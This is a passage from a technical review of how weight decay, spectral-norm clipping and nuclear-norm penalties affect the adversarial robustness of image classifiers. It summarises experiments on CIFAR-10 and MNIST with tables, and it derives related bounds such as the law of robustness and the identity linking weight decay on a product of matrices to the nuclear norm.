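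Bietti and colleagues apply this to convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Earlier work had constructed a kernel whose function space contains such networks, provided that a smooth function replaces the ReLU. Nobody can compute a network's norm in that space directly, so Bietti and colleagues derive penalties from lower or upper bounds on it.

One lower bound on the norm is the largest change in score that a small L2 change to an input can cause. Penalising it resembles adversarial training but needs no labels. Another is the largest gradient of the score with respect to the input. Penalties can also be derived from small shifts, rotations and other deformations of an image. In practice, the search for the largest value covers only one small batch of training examples at a time, so the network may still be much more sensitive elsewhere.

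The quantity above the norm increases with the spectral norm of each layer. The training method either penalises these spectral norms or caps them. The cap is tightened gradually because training barely progressed when the final cap applied from the start.

The first experiment measured clean accuracy, using only 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and randomly flipped and cropped copies of them. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks with 11 and 18 layers.

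| Training method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 50.70% | 45.23% |
| Weight decay | 51.32% | 44.85% |
| L2 PGD training | 51.25% | 45.80% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 54.64% | 47.01% |
| Gradient penalty | 54.80% | 48.99% |
| Gradient penalty and spectral-norm cap | 55.24% | 49.06% |

Ordinary weight decay made little difference, while penalties on sensitivity improved results by about two to five points. Bietti and colleagues tuned each method on another 10,000 labelled images, which someone with only 1,000 examples wouldn't have.

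The robustness tests used VGG-11 models trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 40 steps of PGD under L2 budgets. Spectral-norm constraints alone did not produce robust models. PGD training did, and adding a spectral-norm cap to it helped further. The spectral-norm constraint has the better guarantee because it limits the whole norm from above, but on its own it was a less effective defence than PGD training. This is probably because a product of spectral norms can greatly overstate how sensitive a network is near real images.

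### Smooth fits need many parameters

Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust networks need more capacity seems to contradict the case for simplicity. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theorem in the same direction. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d coordinates each, and fits them more closely than the true function would. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

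Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n × d / p)

A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n examples, but about n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is the number of coordinates in each example. For 60,000 examples with 784 coordinates each, a model with 60,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 28. Lowering that bound to 1 takes about 47 million parameters.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so a function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a set of N such functions, the probability that at least one matches is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters of bounded size behaves like a set of about exp(p) functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for a match to be likely.

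The bound is nearly the best possible. A model with n × (d + 1) parameters can store every training input and its label, then place a smooth bump of the right height at each input.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the theorem with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results. By their reading, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If MNIST digits vary in only 15 to 150 directions, the theorem requires 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments used L-infinity attacks and measured robust accuracy on new images, whereas the theorem concerns L2 smoothness and training error.

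The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions are nearly constant on most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it, about n parameters may be enough. The lower bound for general data grows only as the d-th root of n, which is about 1.01 for MNIST (n = 60,000 images, d = 784 pixels).

For norm penalties, the most important assumption is that the model fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model. An L2 penalty can serve the same purpose, as ridge regression did in the linear example.

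### Many parameters, small weights

Parameter count and norm can change independently. For example, one ReLU unit in a two-layer network can be replaced with two copies whose incoming and outgoing weights are all divided by √2. Each copy contributes half of the original output, so the network computes the same function. The sum of squared weights also stays the same, but the two copies have twice as many parameters as the original unit. Repeating this can make the network arbitrarily large without changing its L2 norm.

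Copies of a unit add no flexibility, so parameter count is also a poor measure of capacity. Shmalo (2026) proves a version of Bubeck and Sellke's law for two-layer ReLU networks in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. This version depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes along which the function bends. Copies of a unit bend the function along the same hyperplane, so they count once. The result holds for weights of any size, whereas Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law.

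Limiting the norm restricts a large network in a different way. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, consider two-layer networks with k hidden units. They cap the L2 norm of the outgoing weights at A and that of each unit's incoming weights at B. Any such network that nearly fits n random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least

c/(A × B) × √(n/k)

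for a small constant c. Tighter caps raise this minimum, which looks like the opposite of what a norm penalty should do. But the same caps also keep the Lipschitz constant below A × B × √k. Once they are tight enough, the minimum exceeds the maximum, so no network in the set can fit the random labels. A sufficiently tight norm cap therefore prevents a network from memorising noise, however many parameters it has.

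A smooth network can still fail on data it has not seen. Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a network can fit random labels with one ReLU unit per training point, each of which outputs zero at every other training point. If the incoming weights have length 1 and the outgoing weight is 2 or −2, a network for 60,000 points has an L2 norm of about 550. Yet few units are active for any one input, so the output changes slowly and the network is robust at its training points, even though its predictions on new points are useless.

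*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the gap between a model's error under attack on its training data and on new data. For example, if the label noise has variance 0.25, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that fits the training labels exactly has a squared error of at most 0.01 on the training data under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.1. On new data, its squared error is at least 0.25 even without an attack, because no function can predict the noise.

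The theory supports the claim that a model of any size generalises better under attack if its norm is small relative to its margins, so "simpler is more robust" is misleading if "simpler" means fewer parameters. But the claim about norms doesn't describe how adversarial training works in practice. When Bietti and colleagues trained networks against stronger PGD attacks, the networks became less sensitive near the training images while the product of their spectral norms rose.

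## Does an L2 penalty make a deep network robust?

The rise in that product is a problem for the usual argument for weight decay in deep networks. The argument is that small weights keep each layer's spectral norm small, which keeps the product of those norms small. The product is an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant, which holds across all inputs. If that constant is small, the network's output can't change much near any input, so small attacks should fail.

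### From layer norms to a guaranteed radius

Suppose an attacker moves an input by an L2 distance of epsilon. Each layer multiplies the size of the change by at most its spectral norm, and the ReLU that follows can't enlarge it, because setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart. The final scores therefore move by at most epsilon times the product of the layers' spectral norms. The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) relies on this bound, as do most defences that limit layers one at a time.

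Together with a margin, the bound gives a guarantee. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, the list of scores moves by at most L × epsilon in L2 length. The attacker does best to split this movement equally between lowering the right class's score and raising its best rival's, which cuts the margin by √2 × L × epsilon. So no L2 attack can succeed within

safe radius = margin / (√2 × L)

With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, a margin of 1 guarantees a radius of about 0.71, more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. But if a network has ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, L could be as large as 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If nothing else is known about the network, a margin of 1 then guarantees a radius of only 0.0007, and guaranteeing a radius of 0.5 requires a margin of about 724.

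A network's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the product of its layers' spectral norms. Suppose the odd layers of a ten-layer network double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even layers do the reverse. Every spectral norm is 2 and the product is 1,024, but each pair of layers cancels out, so the network returns any positive input unchanged and its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product is accurate only if consecutive layers' directions of greatest stretch line up and the ReLUs preserve the change.

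Weight decay is less directly tied to the guarantee, because it penalizes the L2 norm, which caps the spectral norm only indirectly. For example, ten layers that each apply the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix leave a positive input unchanged, but the product of their L2 norms is 10¹⁵. If weight decay reduced that product to 1, it would also shrink the output by a factor of 10¹⁵.

As with linear models, shrinking the signal also shrinks the margin. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) point out that in a ReLU network with no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores by c once per layer. Halving the weights of a ten-layer network divides both its scores and its Lipschitz constant by 1,024, so its predictions and safe radius stay the same.

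On their account, weight decay affects robustness only through the training loss. It shrinks the scores, which makes the class probabilities less extreme, so images that the network already gets right keep contributing to the loss and training keeps adjusting the boundary around them. In a linear model under L2 attack, adversarial training instead moves every training point a distance epsilon closer to the boundary before computing the loss. If epsilon is too large, most points land on the wrong side and training breaks down, as happened to their linear model at an epsilon of 0.5. Too much weight decay only gives a poor fit. They concluded that weight decay was the sounder method, but the most robust CIFAR-10 models on record are adversarially trained.

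### Global and local sensitivity

Liang and Huang dispute two steps in the argument. They prove that the norms of all the layers in a ReLU network can be arbitrarily large while the network's output is constant. For example, suppose a network's input is a single number. The first layer multiplies it by 1,000, and the ReLU makes the result zero or positive. The second layer multiplies that by −1,000, and the ReLU turns it into zero. Both layers have a norm of 1,000, but the output is zero for every input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 0.

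They also prove that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, provided that inputs from different classes are always more than 2 × epsilon apart. An attacker can reach only points within epsilon of a real input, so the network's output can change sharply elsewhere without making it less robust. Suppose the inputs in one class are all at 0, those in the other are all at 1, and epsilon is 0.1. A function that outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.5, rises steadily to 1 at 0.501 and stays there has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, yet no attack within epsilon can change its output. Robustness depends on the local Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output changes per unit change of input within the attacker's reach. Liang and Huang cite measurements showing that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are much more than 2 × epsilon apart for the usual values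 of epsilon.

These results show that robustness doesn't require small norms. They leave open whether small norms help, since the safe radius still holds for any network whose margins are large compared with its Lipschitz constant. Such classifiers exist under the same assumption about the classes. For example, a classifier could score each class by the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class. No score can then change by more than the distance the input moves. An attacked input stays within epsilon of its own class and more than epsilon from every other, so the classifier is perfectly robust and has low sensitivity everywhere. Both kinds of robust classifier are possible, and experiments are needed to find out which kind, if either, training produces.

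### Evidence in favour of weight decay

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor began with a linear model, a logistic regression that classifies MNIST digits as 3s or 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a 99% error rate on this task under FGSM with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor ran the same attack on models trained with penalties.

| Training method | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
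|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty of 0.05, starting from the difference between the class means | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Training on FGSM examples | about 4% | 29% |

The L1 penalty beat the L2 penalty of the same strength, as the dual-norm argument predicts for an L-infinity attack. Training on FGSM examples did better still, but the resulting model relied heavily on a few pixels, and changing about 20 of them defeated it. The L2-penalised model held up reasonably well against both attacks, which is the main reason Galloway, Tanay and Taylor preferred it. They think adversarial training opens new weaknesses as it closes others.

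One experiment compared a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without an L2 penalty of 0.001. The network had four layers, 184,800 parameters and no batch normalisation. Against 20 steps of PGD with L-infinity budgets below 16/255, the penalty usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by at most 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the unpenalised network did better, though accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. The penalty also made the first layer's filters smoother and set some unneeded ones to exactly zero.

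However, they seem to have trained both versions of this network on PGD examples. If so, the gain of 3 to 6 points comes from adding weight decay to adversarial training, and they did not test weight decay alone on this network.

They also compared the penalised network with an adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues that had about 250 times as many parameters. The large network was more accurate under L-infinity attacks until the maximum change to each pixel value passed 40/255, five times the usual limit. When they swapped 26% of the pixel values at random, rather than choosing changes to fool the networks, the small network classified 63.1% of images correctly and the large one 31.7%. They also tried an attack that alters a few pixel values chosen for their effect on the network's scores. On ten images, with up to 1% of the values in each altered, the attack succeeded 20% of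 the time against the small network and 33% against the large one. With 100 images, the rates were 26.9% and 28.4%, so most of the small network's advantage on ten images was probably chance. The two networks also differ in size, depth and training procedure, so even a clear difference in robustness couldn't be attributed to weight decay.

### Four networks under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang tested norm penalties without adversarial training. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs at each of several weight-decay strengths, then ran AutoAttack under L-infinity budgets. At 8/255 and 4/255, every network's robust accuracy was essentially zero, whatever the penalty. They saw an effect only after lowering the budget to 1/255. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 1/255, in per cent.

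| Weight decay | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX-200MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 / 60.2 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 91.8 / 34.8 |
| 0.00001 | 90.2 / 60.3 | 92.7 / 40.9 | 92.4 / 34.8 | 91.3 / 31.0 |
| 0.0001 | 90.1 / 60.6 | 93.1 / 33.9 | 93.0 / 37.0 | 92.3 / 30.0 |
| 0.001 | 91.7 / 60.5 | 94.1 / 33.7 | 93.9 / 32.8 | 94.4 / 30.3 |
| 0.01 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.6 / 23.7 |

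In each of the four networks, the strongest decay raised clean accuracy, by 1.1 to 1.8 points, and lowered robust accuracy, by 3.9 to 12.2 points. Weaker decay had mixed effects. ResNet-18 did best with a very small amount of decay, while RegNetX did worse at every strength. Liang and Huang give a single figure for each setting, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but the drops in robust accuracy under the strongest decay look too large and consistent to be chance.

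They also tried singular value clipping and their own method, norm decay, which limit layer norms more directly. Norm decay penalises either the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any single output of a layer or the largest sum leaving any single input. The first sum is the most that an L-infinity change of size 1 in the layer's input can move any output. For a convolution, both sums can be computed up to 14,000 times faster than the spectral norm, and the penalty shrinks only the weights that contribute to the largest sum. They left out networks with orthogonal layers, which change the architecture as well as the norms.

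*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* reports results that are more mixed than its title suggests. Clipping ResNet-18's singular values at 1.5 raised its robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2% and its clean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.2%. A moderate norm-decay penalty raised VGG-11's robust accuracy from 60.2% to 62.5%. Across all four networks and all methods, robust accuracy was higher than without a penalty in 22 of 64 settings. None of these gains comes close to real protection, because they all disappear at 4/255.

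Liang and Huang conjecture that a network trained under a norm penalty has fewer ways to fit the data and may need higher local sensitivity to stay accurate. They did not measure local sensitivity in these networks.

They also tested whether robust networks have smaller layer norms, by training the same four architectures with three methods of adversarial training. The robust networks' layer norms were about as large as those of the ordinary networks or larger, and the gap was widest for ResNet-18 and SENet-18. The norm was again the largest sum of absolute weights feeding one output, so the result doesn't necessarily hold for spectral norms, but it agrees with what Bietti and colleagues found for the product of spectral norms.

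### Why normalisation cancels a norm limit

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers subtract each feature's mean over the batch, divide by its standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift.

Suppose a feature takes the values 1 and 3 on a batch of two images. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so batch normalisation gives −1 and 1. Doubling the weights changes the values to 2 and 6. The mean is now 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalisation again gives −1 and 1. The size of the weights therefore doesn't affect what the rest of the network receives, except through a tiny constant that the layer adds to avoid dividing by zero. Layer, instance and group normalisation average over different sets of numbers but cancel the scale in the same way.

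At inference, a batch normalisation layer normally uses fixed averages from training, so it only multiplies each feature by a constant and shifts it. If weight decay has halved the weights of the preceding layer, the stored standard deviation is also halved and the constant is doubled. The smaller weights halve the effect of an attacker's change to the input, and the normalisation layer doubles it again. A bound on the network's sensitivity has to include these constants, which a product of the convolutions' norms leaves out. For the same reason, the layer norms that Liang and Huang measured are weak evidence about sensitivity wherever a normalisation layer follows.

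Weight decay can still change which network training finds. Halving the weights before a normalisation layer doubles their gradient, because a small change to them then has twice the effect on the output. Under plain gradient descent, each step is then twice as large and the weights are half the size, so the relative change is four times as large. Decay on these layers therefore acts rather like a higher learning rate. It has its ordinary effect only on layers with no normalisation after them, which usually include the last layer.

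Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, report that batch normalisation lowered robustness to small adversarial changes and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. When they replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, the link between vulnerability and input dimension disappeared. This result bears on the dispute about whether high-dimensional inputs are inherently more vulnerable. It is also evidence for weight decay as a replacement for batch normalisation, but it doesn't imply that adding weight decay to a normalised network will help.

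### Clipping with and without batch normalisation

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tested this more directly by clipping the spectral norm of each layer to 1. His method, FastClip, estimates each layer's largest singular value during training. Every 100 steps, it lowers any estimated value above 1 to 1, without rescaling the rest of the layer. He tested a version of ResNet-18 that halves the sum wherever two paths join, so that the joins don't add to the Lipschitz constant. He attacked it with 50-step PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification.

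| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Layers clipped, batch normalisation left alone | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Layers and batch normalisation clipped separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
| Each layer clipped jointly with its batch normalisation | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Layers clipped, batch normalisation removed | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

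With batch normalisation in place, clipping the other layers hardly changed accuracy under PGD attacks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that batch normalisation compensated for the clipping, as the arithmetic predicts. In a small network trained on MNIST, tightening the limit on the convolution's spectral norm increased the spectral norm of the batch normalisation layer, and the norm of the two together fell only slightly. In the clipped ResNet-18, the convolutions each had a norm of 1, but a convolution and its batch normalisation together could have a much larger norm.

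The last row of the table combines clipping with the removal of batch normalisation. The comparison doesn't include a network with neither clipping nor batch normalisation, so removing batch normalisation might account for much of the rise from 24.5% to 41.4%. In another experiment, he varied only the limit on the layers of a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, and tighter limits gave higher robust accuracy. Tighter limits also made adversarial examples for one network more likely to fool another with the same limit, which helps an attacker who has to create them using a substitute network.

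In the two rows where he also controlled batch normalisation, accuracy under PGD stayed at about 25%, far below the 41.4% of the network with no batch normalisation. This is harder to explain, because clipping the batch normalisation layers as well should have restored the benefit if cancellation were the whole problem. The attack budget was 0.02 in those two rows. He doesn't state it for the others, though he compares them as if the attacks were the same. Clipping each layer jointly with its normalisation also brought the combined norms towards 1 only slowly.

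Batch normalisation may therefore do damage that has little to do with norms. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the damage to the fixed averages, which describe ordinary training images and no longer fit once an attack shifts the inputs. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2021) looks instead at non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class of an ordinary image but that a small change to the image can reverse. On either account, limiting the layer norms would not remove the weakness.

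Removing batch normalisation isn't always practical. Deep Layer Aggregation, the other network Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tested, would not train without it under the default settings. When he removed it from ResNet-18, clean accuracy ranged from 19.8% to 88.8% across four older clipping methods.

### Exponential sensitivity with every norm at 1

Soleymani and colleagues, in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove how badly per-layer limits can fail. In their networks, every weight matrix is orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects its input and has a spectral norm of exactly 1. The networks have no ReLUs, and a simplified batch normalisation follows each matrix. For any depth, they show that some choice of orthogonal matrices gives

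Lipschitz constant ≥ C × e^(γ × depth)

where C and γ are positive constants that don't depend on depth. Without normalisation, the Lipschitz constant of the same network would be 1.

The growth comes from nearly redundant features. If two features take almost the same values across a batch, a rotation can replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The difference is tiny, say 0.001 in length, and normalisation scales it up to length 1, which magnifies small changes in it up to a thousandfold. The proof repeats gentler versions of this step over many layers. It starts from two almost identical batches, one with exactly redundant features and one with very slightly independent features. After enough layers, the independent features have grown to full size while the redundant ones are still redundant, so the outputs are far apart.

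The effect can change a classifier's decision. With one linear output on top, the network classifies some input correctly by a fixed margin but misclassifies it after a change whose size shrinks exponentially with depth. Such a network would count as safe under a certificate based only on the norms of its weight matrices.

The theorem is about the worst case, and Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights to produce it. There is no proof that ordinary training leads to such weights. When the researchers measured random pairs of nearby inputs in the same kind of network, they found almost no growth with depth, but this is only partly reassuring because an attacker looks for the worst pair. The theorem also assumes that the normalisation layers compute their statistics from the batch under attack, whereas a network in use normally has fixed statistics, which an attacker can't influence.

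Their experiments test the related prediction that changes which add new directions to an image do more harm than equally large changes that only rescale existing directions. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, noise added to individual pixels, rows or columns reduced accuracy much more than noise that altered only the image's singular values. But the noise was random, and the experiment altered single images, whereas the theorem is about redundancy across a batch of inputs. The result supports the idea that normalised networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others, but it doesn't show that the exponential growth causes real adversarial examples.

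### How much of the conflict this explains

The cancellation accounts for part of the disagreement. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor's small network had no normalisation, so weight decay could limit its sensitivity. The standard designs of ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX all include batch normalisation, so weight decay mostly shrinks weights whose scale the next layer divides out. The original VGG-11 has no batch normalisation, and its robust accuracy fell the least under strong decay, by 3.9 points compared with 8.8 to 12.2 for the others.

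But clipping lowered VGG-11's robust accuracy at every limit, by 3.5 to 11.4 points, and raised ResNet-18's at three of the four limits. If normalisation were the main reason that norm limits fail, clipping should have helped VGG-11 the most. However, many versions of VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 add batch normalisation, and if this one did, the comparison can't test that explanation.

Cancellation also predicts that decay will have little effect, but strong decay did substantial harm. The cause might be the higher effective learning rate or, as Liang and Huang suggest, a loss of local smoothness, but their experiments can't show which.

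Whether a network has another defence may matter as much. The gain in Galloway, Tanay and Taylor's deep network probably came on top of adversarial training, whereas Liang and Huang's networks had no other defence. Both findings can hold if weight decay slightly improves an already robust network but can't make an ordinary one robust. The penalty strengths aren't comparable either, because the small network used the Adam optimiser, under which an L2 penalty and weight decay aren't equivalent.

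A direct test would train one architecture with and without normalisation at several strengths of weight decay, with no adversarial training, and run AutoAttack on every version. The closest experiment is Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's, on a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. Clipping its spectral norms to tighter limits made the network more robust, but he used clipping instead of weight decay, and his attacks were weaker than AutoAttack.

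## What does a nuclear-norm penalty do to a network, and did it make networks more robust?

A nuclear-norm penalty subtracts the same amount from each of a layer's singular values, so the smallest reach zero first and the rank falls. Weight decay shrinks them all by the same percentage, and clipping lowers only the largest ones.

### Subtracting from the singular values

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the output directions to which W sends them, and Σ contains the singular values. After an ordinary training step, the exact nuclear-norm update works as follows:

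1. Compute the decomposition of the new weights.
2. Subtract a constant τ, the learning rate times the penalty strength, from every singular value.
3. Set any negative results to zero and multiply the three matrices back together.

This gives the matrix that minimises τ times its nuclear norm plus half its squared L2 distance from the weights before the update. Each singular value σ becomes the s ≥ 0 that minimises τs + (s − σ)²/2. The slope of this expression is τ + s − σ, which is zero at s = σ − τ. If σ is smaller than τ, the slope is positive for every allowed s, so the best choice is s = 0.

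The table compares subtracting 0.3 with a 10% weight decay, starting from singular values of 5, 1 and 0.2.

| Update | Singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1, 0.2 | 1.21 |
| Subtract 0.3 once | 4.7, 0.7, 0 | 1.14 |
| Decay by 10% once | 4.5, 0.9, 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Subtract 0.3 ten times | 2, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Decay by 10% ten times | 1.74, 0.35, 0.07 | 1.21 |

Weight decay alone never changes the effective rank, which doesn't depend on scale.

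A squared L2 penalty pulls a singular value toward zero less strongly as the value shrinks, so any direction that improves the fit even slightly keeps some weight. The nuclear norm pulls equally hard all the way to zero, so a direction at zero stays there unless using it would lower the loss by more than the penalty strength per unit of singular value. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) describes this as soft selection, in contrast to fixing the rank in advance.

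Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs, so it can undo a change of scale but can't restore a direction that the penalty has removed. A nuclear-norm penalty can therefore have a lasting effect even in normalised networks.

### Avoiding the decomposition

González-Martínez and Liu (2026) point out in *SLORR* that decomposing every weight matrix at every training step takes too much computation for large networks. Approximate methods compute only the product UVᵀ, called the polar factor. It has the same singular vectors as W, but all its nonzero singular values are 1, so subtracting τUVᵀ from W lowers each nonzero singular value of W by τ.

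Matrix multiplications are enough to approximate the polar factor. The simplest version of the Newton–Schulz method divides W by its L2 norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

X ← ½ X(3I − XᵀX)

where I is the identity matrix. Each repetition turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2 and leaves the directions alone. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Very small values take longer, because one repetition multiplies them by at most 1.5.

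Spectral weight decay, a method from Andriianov and colleagues, applies a related polynomial five times. Unlike the exact update, it subtracts the full τ even from singular values smaller than τ. With τ = 0.3, the values 5, 1 and 0.2 become 4.7, 0.7 and −0.1, and the last of these is a singular value of 0.1 with its output direction reversed. The method therefore leaves small singular values where the exact update would leave zeros. This did no harm in their comparison on a language model with 124 million parameters. Effective rank changed in nearly the same way under both updates, and the exact update ended with a higher validation loss. Applying the exact update only once every 10 to 50 steps gave the same results.

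For a matrix whose shorter side is P and longer side is Q, González-Martínez and Liu count 4P²Q + 2P³ operations per repetition, and they usually use six repetitions. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, that comes to 36 billion operations, about as much work as passing 6,000 inputs forwards and backwards through the layer. With large batches, this is a small share of the total training computation. They measured an overhead of less than 8% on image models and less than 1% on language models. On ViT-L/16, a large image model, their method added 5.5% to the training time, while another method that recomputed decompositions every five steps tripled it.

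Andriianov and colleagues more than halved the average effective rank (by their entropy-based definition) of a language model with 257 million parameters, while validation loss rose by only 1.1%. They also report greater robustness to wrong training labels, but not to attacks. They trained networks on 3,000 MNIST digits after replacing up to 60% of the labels at random. At 60%, a fully connected network reached 63.6% accuracy on clean test images with spectral weight decay, 45.8% with L2 decay and 45.7% with no decay. On four text-classification tasks, the gain over an L2 penalty was at most 4.6 points.

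The results on exact fits showed that memorising wrong labels can make a model easier to attack, so a penalty that reduces memorisation might also make a model harder to attack. Andriianov and colleagues did not test this by attacking their models.

### Weight decay on a product of matrices

Weight decay on two matrices that a network multiplies together acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as noted earlier, because

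smallest possible value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = nuclear norm of W

where ‖·‖ is the L2 (Frobenius) norm and A and B range over all pairs whose product is W. With single numbers, this is easy to check. Writing 9 as 9 × 1 gives half of 81 + 1, which is 41, but writing it as 3 × 3 gives 9.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, prove the identity by showing that no factorisation can do better than the nuclear norm and then finding one that reaches it. Their lower bound is

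nuclear norm of W ≤ ‖A‖ × ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

To prove the first inequality, we write W as UΣVᵀ. The nuclear norm is then the sum of the diagonal entries of UᵀABV, which equals the inner product of AᵀU and BV (the sum of the products of their matching entries). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖AᵀU‖ × ‖BV‖. That product is at most ‖A‖ × ‖B‖, because the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying by U or V can't increase an L2 norm. The second inequality holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² can't be negative.

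Splitting the singular values evenly between A = U√Σ and B = √ΣVᵀ reaches the bound. Here √Σ contains the square roots of the singular values, so AB = W, and ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² each equal the sum of the singular values.

A two-layer linear network with weight decay on both layers therefore has the same best solutions as a single matrix with a nuclear-norm penalty, if the hidden layer is wide enough not to restrict the rank of the layers' product. The attention layers of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, also multiply some pairs of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them.

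*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that the equivalence also holds for local minima, and that training approaches it exponentially fast. When the weight is a single number w = ab, gradient descent on the loss with small steps changes a² and b² at the same rate, so only weight decay affects the difference between them, and it shrinks that difference exponentially. Once a² and b² are equal, half their sum is the absolute value of ab, which is the nuclear norm of w.

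The argument fails if a ReLU lies between the matrices. Suppose the first layer turns a number x into the pair (x, −x) and the second adds the pair. The product of the two weight matrices is zero, so without a ReLU the output is always zero. With a ReLU, the network computes the absolute value of x. The nuclear norm of the product is zero in both cases, so it does not measure what the network with the ReLU computes.

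Weight decay still has a balancing effect in a ReLU network, but on each hidden unit separately. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the unit's contribution to the output. The penalty is smallest when the two sets of weights have equal L2 norms, so it becomes the incoming norm times the outgoing norm, summed over the units. This sum is never smaller than the nuclear norm of the product of the weight matrices, but it can be much larger, as the absolute-value network shows.

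### Why fewer directions should help

If a layer's singular value along some input direction is zero, moving the input in that direction doesn't change the layer's output, so an attacker has one less way to change it. If the data never vary in that direction, the zero singular value doesn't reduce accuracy. An L2 penalty already removes weight from directions in which the training data never vary. A nuclear-norm penalty can also remove directions in which the data vary a little, if those directions contribute too little to the fit.

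The directions that a nuclear-norm penalty removes first, those with the smallest singular values, are the least useful to an attacker. With singular values of 5, 1 and 0.2, an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.1 can move the output by 0.5 along the first direction and by 0.02 along the last. Subtracting 0.3 from each value lowers the worst case to 0.47, whereas decaying them by 10% lowers it to 0.45. A harmful direction may also have a large singular value, and subtraction shrinks the largest values by the smallest proportion. The tilted classifier, for example, needed a weight of 10 to use a coordinate that hardly varied.

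The case for low rank is stronger for L-infinity attacks, which can shift every pixel by up to epsilon. Langenberg and colleagues point out that such an attack can move an input with n coordinates by an L2 distance of epsilon × √n. For an MNIST digit and an epsilon of 0.05, this distance is 1.4, and the change can have components along many weak directions at once. They therefore expected reducing the dimension to help, and they proved that it does for a two-class linear classifier, under one condition.

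Their theorem assumes that all the data lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Let Q be the projection onto this subspace, which keeps the part of a vector inside it and discards the rest. The theorem compares a classifier with weights w to one with weights Qw. If

effective sparsity of Qw ≤ effective sparsity of w

then both classifiers have the same clean accuracy, and the error of the projected one under L-infinity attack is no higher. Effective sparsity is the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, as before.

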